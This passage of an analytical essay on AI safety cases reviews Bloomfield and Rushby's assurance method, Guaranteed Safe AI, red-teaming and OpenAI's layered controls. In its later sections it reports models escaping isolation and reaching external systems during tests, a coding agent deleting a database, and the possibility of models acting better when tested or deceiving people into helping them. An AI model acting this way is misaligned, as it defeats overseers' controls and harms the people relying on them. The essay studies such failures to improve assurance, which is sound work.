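The side-claim is that every serious forward collision begins with a demand that the brake fails to meet. Multiplying the two rates gives 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8 collisions per hour, the rate stated in the top claim.

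Engineers can support the brake claim by traditional means. The AI claim is only about how often emergencies reach the brake. It does not require the layer to identify every object correctly, or anyone to understand how the layer works. With the flat prior used earlier, 30,000 hours without a demand on the brake give 95% confidence in the AI claim, and 100 test cars driving ten hours a day would complete those hours in a month. If the layer turned out to be ten times worse than claimed, the collision rate would rise tenfold. But the same fleet would log about one demand a day, so engineers would probably notice the problem before anyone was hurt.

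Authors and reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts about the case, and attach each one to the part it concerns. Until they resolve a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the case or the car, unless the flaw is small enough to accept. If they refute it, they can keep it on record for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

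One defeater is that the engineers tested the brake on ordinary emergencies, but those that get past the AI layer may be harder. Suppose that without the layer the brake is needed once every 100 hours and fails one time in 10,000, which gives one collision in a million hours. Suppose also that all its failures come from the hardest 1% of emergencies, in which it fails one time in 100. If the layer resolves all the other emergencies and none of the hard ones, the brake is needed only once every 10,000 hours, as claimed. But it now fails one time in 100, so there is still one collision in a million hours.

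This defeater succeeds against the original evidence. The engineers have to test the brake on emergencies that get past the AI layer, for example by recreating recorded ones on a track. If the brake can't meet its target in those emergencies, they must improve it or weaken the top claim.

Another defeater is that a fault in the AI computer could block the brake. The engineers might refute this by giving the brake its own radar and power supply, and showing from the wiring and code that no signal from the AI computer can override the brake.

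Some doubts will remain, such as whether a reviewer missed a mistake in the brake's requirements or whether traffic will change after the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such residual doubts by risk. A doubt is significant if it poses too much risk on its own, and the developer cannot leave it in place. A minor doubt is tolerable alone, but many could add up ("10 might be OK, but not 100"), so the developer must show that the total is manageable. Negligible doubts do not matter even in large numbers. The possible mistake in the requirements might be minor if several people had checked them independently, and the developer could keep the doubt about traffic small by continuing to count demands on the brake. Side collisions caused by the AI layer's lane changes fall outside the top claim, so the developer needs another claim for them, and probably another guard.

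### Applying the method to a frontier model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on a case with no such brake. They took an existing template for arguing that an advanced general-purpose model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, and expanded part of it with hypothetical details. Because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, this part relies on reacting quickly. Its claim is that the developer will detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

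- monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day;
- the developer revises the safety case within five more days;
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top safety claim no longer holds.

The defeater is that monitoring may miss attacks, since attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone noticed. Barrett and colleagues thought this defeater quite likely to succeed, in which case the argument fails. To explore the method further, they supposed that monitoring would find every attack but sometimes late, and treated the delay as a residual doubt. This was circular, because the developer has to assess the risk of a residual doubt before accepting it, and the template relies on monitoring precisely because nobody can assess the risk of unknown attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest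 putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm.

They also tried to calculate confidence in the seven-day claim, using two rules that Bloomfield and Rushby offered at the time. One multiplies the confidence in each part, and the other, more cautious, adds up the doubts. With illustrative inputs, the results were about 20% and zero. Reaching 95% for this seven-part fragment would take about 99.3% confidence in every part, and a complete case would have many more parts. Multiplying 100 parts at 99% each would give only 37%. They concluded that such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve, and left open whether any practical method could deliver it for the most serious harms. They still recommended Assurance 2.0, because looking for defeaters and estimating confidence improves a case even when the final number is not credible.

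They tried to obtain better inputs by having 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to succeed. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and they were reproducible, changing little when the team repeated the exercise. But copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

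Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules for general use in August 2025. Under either rule, adding evidence could only lower the calculated confidence, and deleting a branch of the argument would raise it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) replaced them with rules that depend on why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims cover separate hazards, the assessor takes an average weighted by risk. If they are independent grounds for the same conclusion, the assessor multiplies the doubts. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis leave doubts of 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

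The new rules can still give odd results. If the assessor is only 90% confident that testing and static analysis are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again, by that 90%, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the testing would still count if the two were not independent.

The new method gives the same result for Barrett and colleagues' example, about 22%. Each stage depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 48%, 81% and 56%. The calculation does show where effort would help. Even perfect detection would raise the result only to 45%, because the other two stages are also weak.

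### Can a case be deductive in an open world?

Koopman, the self-driving car specialist, objects that a case for a system in the open world cannot be deductive. Nobody can list everything a car may meet on a public road, so an argument that relies on a complete list has a gap.

The answer depends on whether the developers know about the gap. For known unknowns, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim such as "other doubts", which makes the step deductive in form and marks what is missing. The developers can then investigate it or accept it as a residual doubt. Unknown unknowns are harder, because by the 2020 paper's definition a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and such doubts are always possible on a public road. The 2024 wording is easier to meet, since it requires confidence that no decisive doubt remains. For events that nobody foresaw,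 Bloomfield and Rushby turn to resilience, which they call a "formidable challenge".

Koopman is therefore right that uncertainty remains in the case as a whole. A deductive form moves it out of the reasoning and into side-claims such as "we have found all the hazards", which people can support only inductively. This still helps reviewers see what they are being asked to believe. Good design can also reduce what developers have to list. The emergency brake reacts to any obstacle its radar detects, so its developers don't need to list every kind of object, though they do need to consider obstacles that radar misses.

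### Less critical systems, and the tools

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on sound logic at every level of risk, but let a case's authors save money on evidence when an AI system needs only weak or modest assurance. An author might replace static analysis with human inspection, for example, and would then have to argue that the inspectors are competent rather than that the analysis tool works. For cheap devices such as home fridges, Bloomfield and Rushby point to a cut-down approach that uses the same claims, arguments and evidence.

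Even a deductive case can be short if its claim is modest. Suppose a company wants to show that a language model makes a serious mistake in at most one customer letter in 1,000. If checkers found no serious mistakes in about 3,000 randomly chosen letters, the company could have 95% confidence in the claim. The side-claims are that future letters will resemble the sample, that the checkers recognised every serious mistake, and that the model has not changed. The logic takes a few lines. Most of the work is checking the letters, which the company would have to repeat after a major update to the model.

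Software can do part of the work. Authors write cases in ASCE, Adelard's editor for assurance cases. Clarissa, a project with Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas, added tools that assemble arguments from a library of theories, check their structure and show which claims are in doubt because of unresolved defeaters. The structural checks do not cover what the claims mean, so people still have to judge whether each step is sound. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes an attempt to automate some of that judgement with a logical reasoning engine.

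There is still little evidence that the method works in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one published application as "small but realistic", and Barrett and colleagues worked on a fragment. In May 2026 Stroud included AI safety cases alongside nuclear ones in a talk to IFIP WG 10.4, an international working group on dependable computing. Practitioners have been slow to adopt the method. Researchers interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, at most two mentioned Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. Only one viewed putting numbers on confidence positively, and 13 viewed it negatively.

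## Where do they part from other AI safety communities?

Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. In June 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives both "have merit when well executed". By October 2025 they were calling the alignment of opaque systems "an intractable problem" and urging engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. Their practical advice changed less than their wording, since they also described internal tuning as "welcome and necessary", though insufficient.

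Their reason is that a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, and further training still leaves many rare defects. This is a good argument against claiming that an aligned model almost never fails, but a weaker one against alignment research, because imperfect alignment still helps a guarded system. If alignment cuts the AI's own rate of unsafe actions, f, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the earlier bound on unsafe outcomes, f × (1 − p), also falls tenfold with any given guard.

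Alignment researchers can reply that a guard needs a definition of danger, and a general-purpose agent has no fixed specification from which to derive one. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), developers must formalise what counts as a solution if an AI system is to solve open-ended problems reliably, but they can seldom do so without leaving a substantial gap between what they specified and what they intended. That passage concerns the AI's goals, but the people who write a guard's rules face the same gap. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a guard may be unable to tell whether someone who asks a language model to rewrite a text is a non-native speaker improving an essay or a student plagiarising one.

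A capable agent may also find gaps that its guard's designers missed. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), models with reduced safeguards in internal security tests got past controls meant to isolate them. The formula still holds, but p becomes harder to justify, because the guard now counts as free of relevant faults only if it has no gap the agent could exploit. The agent might also behave better in tests than in use, which would make the measured f too low.

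Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guarding is infeasible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks and eventually all of them. They turn instead to ways of aligning its goals with ours. One is the assistance game, in which the AI's goal is to keep learning what a person wants by observing what that person does, though they ask what happens if the person has bad intentions. The concession fits poorly with the October 2025 paper. If nobody can guard or align AGI, protection has to come from outside the system, and the example they give in that paper is "coordinated destructive resistance". Their advice to stop aligning models therefore depends on people being able to guard AI for a long time.

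### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues share Bloomfield and Rushby's low opinion of testing, but they want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

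One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the C program and to lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Finding a proof may require a powerful AI, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so people need to trust only the checker. Outside software the task is much harder, because the world model has to cover every future effect that matters for safety.

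Bloomfield and Rushby objected in December 2024 that Guaranteed Safe AI addresses only three of their eight engineering steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. They say it leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps, though they allow that these may be implicit. They infer from aviation's accident record that verification, the step Guaranteed Safe AI would strengthen, already works best.

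The 737 MAX crashes support this objection. A proof that the MCAS software met its requirements would not have prevented them, because the requirements let the software push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. A defender could answer that Guaranteed Safe AI sets its requirements at a higher level. A verifier could have found the fatal sequence if the specification had required that the aircraft not fly into the ground, and the world model had included failing sensors and realistic pilots. But engineers would first have had to realise that failing sensors and the pilots' reactions belonged in the model. Working that out is hazard analysis, which the proposal makes more valuable but does not do.

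Dalrymple and colleagues address part of the problem. They suggest using several specifications at once and want regulators and the public to be able to inspect and challenge them. They also call for a positive safety case, citing earlier work by Bloomfield in support. ARIA, a British research agency, planned tools in its Safeguarded AI programme to help people write and review world models and specifications, examine sample outcomes and look for failures. This is a form of requirements validation, but the tools don't ensure that reviewers will think of a hazard that the specification leaves out.

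The two camps also overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby place the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues in the trustworthiness perspective, yet its guarantee applies to the AI agent together with the hardware and software around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in operation for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state. They call this "defence in depth", a term Bloomfield and Rushby would also use.

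The programme has since narrowed its focus. Nora Ammann, its director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 thesis aimed to show that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In late 2025 ARIA moved effort away from machine learning and expanded its work on the mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update of 2026 names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, told ARIA (2025) that AI might change society sooner than expected, and that feedback comes faster in information technology. He also cited an American defence project that had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

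The new applications suit the method because engineers can define the required behaviour of a chip or a program far more precisely than they can define "do no harm". The change is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the original proposal as speculative, but ARIA did not give their objection as its reason. ARIA still aims to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI.

### Red-teaming and the companies' safety frameworks

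After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many AI companies published frameworks for managing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The frameworks relied heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach "woefully incommensurate" with the claimed risks. They cite an evaluation in which the best model, OpenAI's o1, failed 26% of the tests and the worst, DeepSeek's R1, failed all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's category of weak assurance means about one failure in 1,000 demands, and o1's failure rate was about 260 times that.

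Red-teaming results are only roughly comparable to a failure rate per demand, because red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, while the rate describes ordinary use. But attackers also choose their inputs, so a low average rate offers little protection against them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Both groups conclude that red-teaming can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that little of it remains.

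Bloomfield and Rushby's other criticism needs updating. In December 2024 they reported that none of the corporate or national frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. A year later, Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has "defense in depth across the model lifecycle" as a main heading. OpenAI isolates models during research. When its own staff use them, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for the public release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment.

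Some of these measures are guards in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Separately, a manual stop can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The network restriction resembles a drone's boundary, since engineers can check it without understanding the model. The manual stop protects only against harms that develop slowly enough for someone to notice them and give the order. It would have been too late to stop the coding agent that deleted a company's database with a single command.

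OpenAI adopted stricter controls after earlier ones failed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during testing. Adding layers after such an incident is sensible, but a list of layers doesn't show how often they would all fail together. Estimating that requires evidence about each layer and about the failures they share.

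OpenAI now says that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. That difficulty is also the basis of OpenAI's best reply to Bloomfield and Rushby. If developers had to wait for a case as rigorous as those in aviation, they could not train frontier models at all, so they should improve their safeguards as they learn. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing where some failures are tolerable, but they would not accept it where a failure could be catastrophic. By their standard, a developer who cannot yet make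 the case has not justified taking the risk.

They also disagree with companies and regulators about the form that rules should take. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, and draws on risk management standards such as ISO 42001. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer explicit safety goals supported by an assurance case. They say other industries moved away from codes of practice after learning that assurance has to start from the hazards of a particular system in a particular setting. A frontier developer can object that it doesn't know the setting. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a real difficulty and suggest working through a set of representative applications instead.

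The two sides have moved closer on outside scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby want people inside AI companies to examine the technology, as aviation engineers do on behalf of the US regulator, because only those close to a product know enough to anticipate its hazards. They admit that the 737 MAX exposed the weakness of that arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards on site. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication.

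### Which risks come first?

Bloomfield and Rushby think that companies and governments worry too much about human extinction and too little about AI only slightly better than today's, which they call AFGI, for "Artificial Fairly General (or Fairly Good) Intelligence". AFGI can do damage without outperforming people if it is good enough and cheap enough to replace them, as when machine-written press releases and propaganda crowd out well-researched journalism. They also expect unemployment, a loss of trust in institutions, and a gradual decline in people's ability to recognise what is true. Small harms add up at this scale, since a model that gave a billion answers a day, with one harmful error per million, would make 1,000 harmful errors daily.

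Some of this damage could occur without any component failing. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for disasters that arise when parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody anticipated. He argued that they are more likely in systems with interactive complexity, which makes effects hard to foresee, and tight coupling, which lets trouble spread before anyone can intervene. For example, if job applicants use AI to polish their letters and employers use AI to pick the most polished ones, employers may end up rejecting good candidates who wrote their own letters, even though both tools do what their makers intended. A guard on either tool would not detect a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby expect more such failures as language models enter social life, because it becomes unclear where the system ends.

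Their main remedy is resilience. They want public agencies, citizen groups and the organisations responsible for particular risks to watch for slow changes in society as well as sudden accidents. They also want engineers to loosen tight coupling, for example by leaving people time and alternatives to work around a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to events that designers planned for from resilience to events they didn't. Redundancy can often provide the first kind. The second may need spare resources and more varied systems, which cost more and can make the system worse at handling expected events.

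Those who put existential risk first can base a strong reply on Bloomfield and Rushby's own claims. They say that resilience does not directly apply to irreversible harms, because nobody can recover from them and do better next time. It can help only through early warnings and the study of near misses. That is a reason to work on such harms early, even if they are unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that existential threats would need massive assurance even at low probability, and that regulators settle for trivial tests. If so, the threats call for more work, and it is hard to see why attention to them should count as a distraction.

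In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby mentioned in a footnote that others considered the focus on existential risk a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On this view, talk of extinction distracts governments from the harms that companies already cause. In October 2025, they made the charge themselves, calling the focus "a distraction amounting to regulatory capture". They offered no evidence there that companies had gained from it.

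Dalrymple and colleagues trace worries about advanced machines back through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to Samuel Butler in 1863, long before today's companies had anything to gain. They also say that concerns about existential and immediate risks are compatible and raise similar technical problems. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists frontier safety alongside youth safety, jobs and deepfakes. But a company can list a topic without accepting rules about it, so the agenda doesn't refute the charge. Better evidence would be a record of which rules companies opposed, and whether governments dropped rules on everyday harms while they debated extinction.

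The boundary between the two sets of risks has also become less clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools, can discover and exploit new weaknesses in many well-defended systems with little human direction. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about near-term systems, since they had listed automated searches for vulnerabilities among the dangers of AFGI. It also means that AI systems now pose one of the severe risks that the companies' frameworks were written to address.

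### Is AGI remote?

Bloomfield and Rushby's ranking of risks depends partly on AGI being far away, and their wording on this varies. In October 2024 they wrote that current technology "will not lead to AGI". In June 2025 they considered its timing unknowable and conceded that it might come soon, though they also wrote that the necessary ability to think was not yet in sight. By October 2025 they again described the threats as remote.

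One reason they give is that language models are "model-free". A self-driving car has an explicit model of the road for predicting what will happen, whereas a language model learns statistical associations between pieces of text. They argue that AGI would need to build and use general models of the world. In the same October 2024 paper, they allow that implicit models "possibly emerge" from those associations, but then conclude that language models have no world model at all.

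Experiments support the allowance more than the conclusion. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that such an internal model can be unreliable. They trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it nearly always gave valid directions. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that could not exist, and its directions became much worse when they added detours.

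Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This is further evidence against the forecast, because it is hard to explain how a system could help produce a new proof of that depth without a usable representation of the mathematical objects involved. Mathematics is a favourable case, since a computer can reject every wrong step, and success there doesn't establish an accurate model of a hospital or a street. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim about assurance holds up better than their prediction about AGI, because an implicit model can be powerful enough to solve famous problems and still contain errors that nobody can locate in advance.

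Their other reason is that machines lack shared intentionality, the ability to form a team around common goals and plans. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people dominate the planet because they cooperate and build on one another's ideas. Wolves and ants also act together, but a wolf can't persuade its pack to adopt a new idea. Until AGI can do something comparable, they say, people can always outwit it by acting together. They caution that bad actors could still use AGI, and that people have to be willing to cooperate, which history suggests they sometimes are not.

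Neither the proof nor Astra's hacking ability shows that machines have shared intentionality in this sense, but they may not need it to be dangerous. Humans have to persuade one another because they start with different knowledge and aims, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of one model with the same training and instructions. Those copies could divide up a task and exchange results without having to persuade each other. An AI system could also pay people or deceive them into helping it, and so benefit from the human cooperation that Bloomfield and Rushby rely on as a defence.
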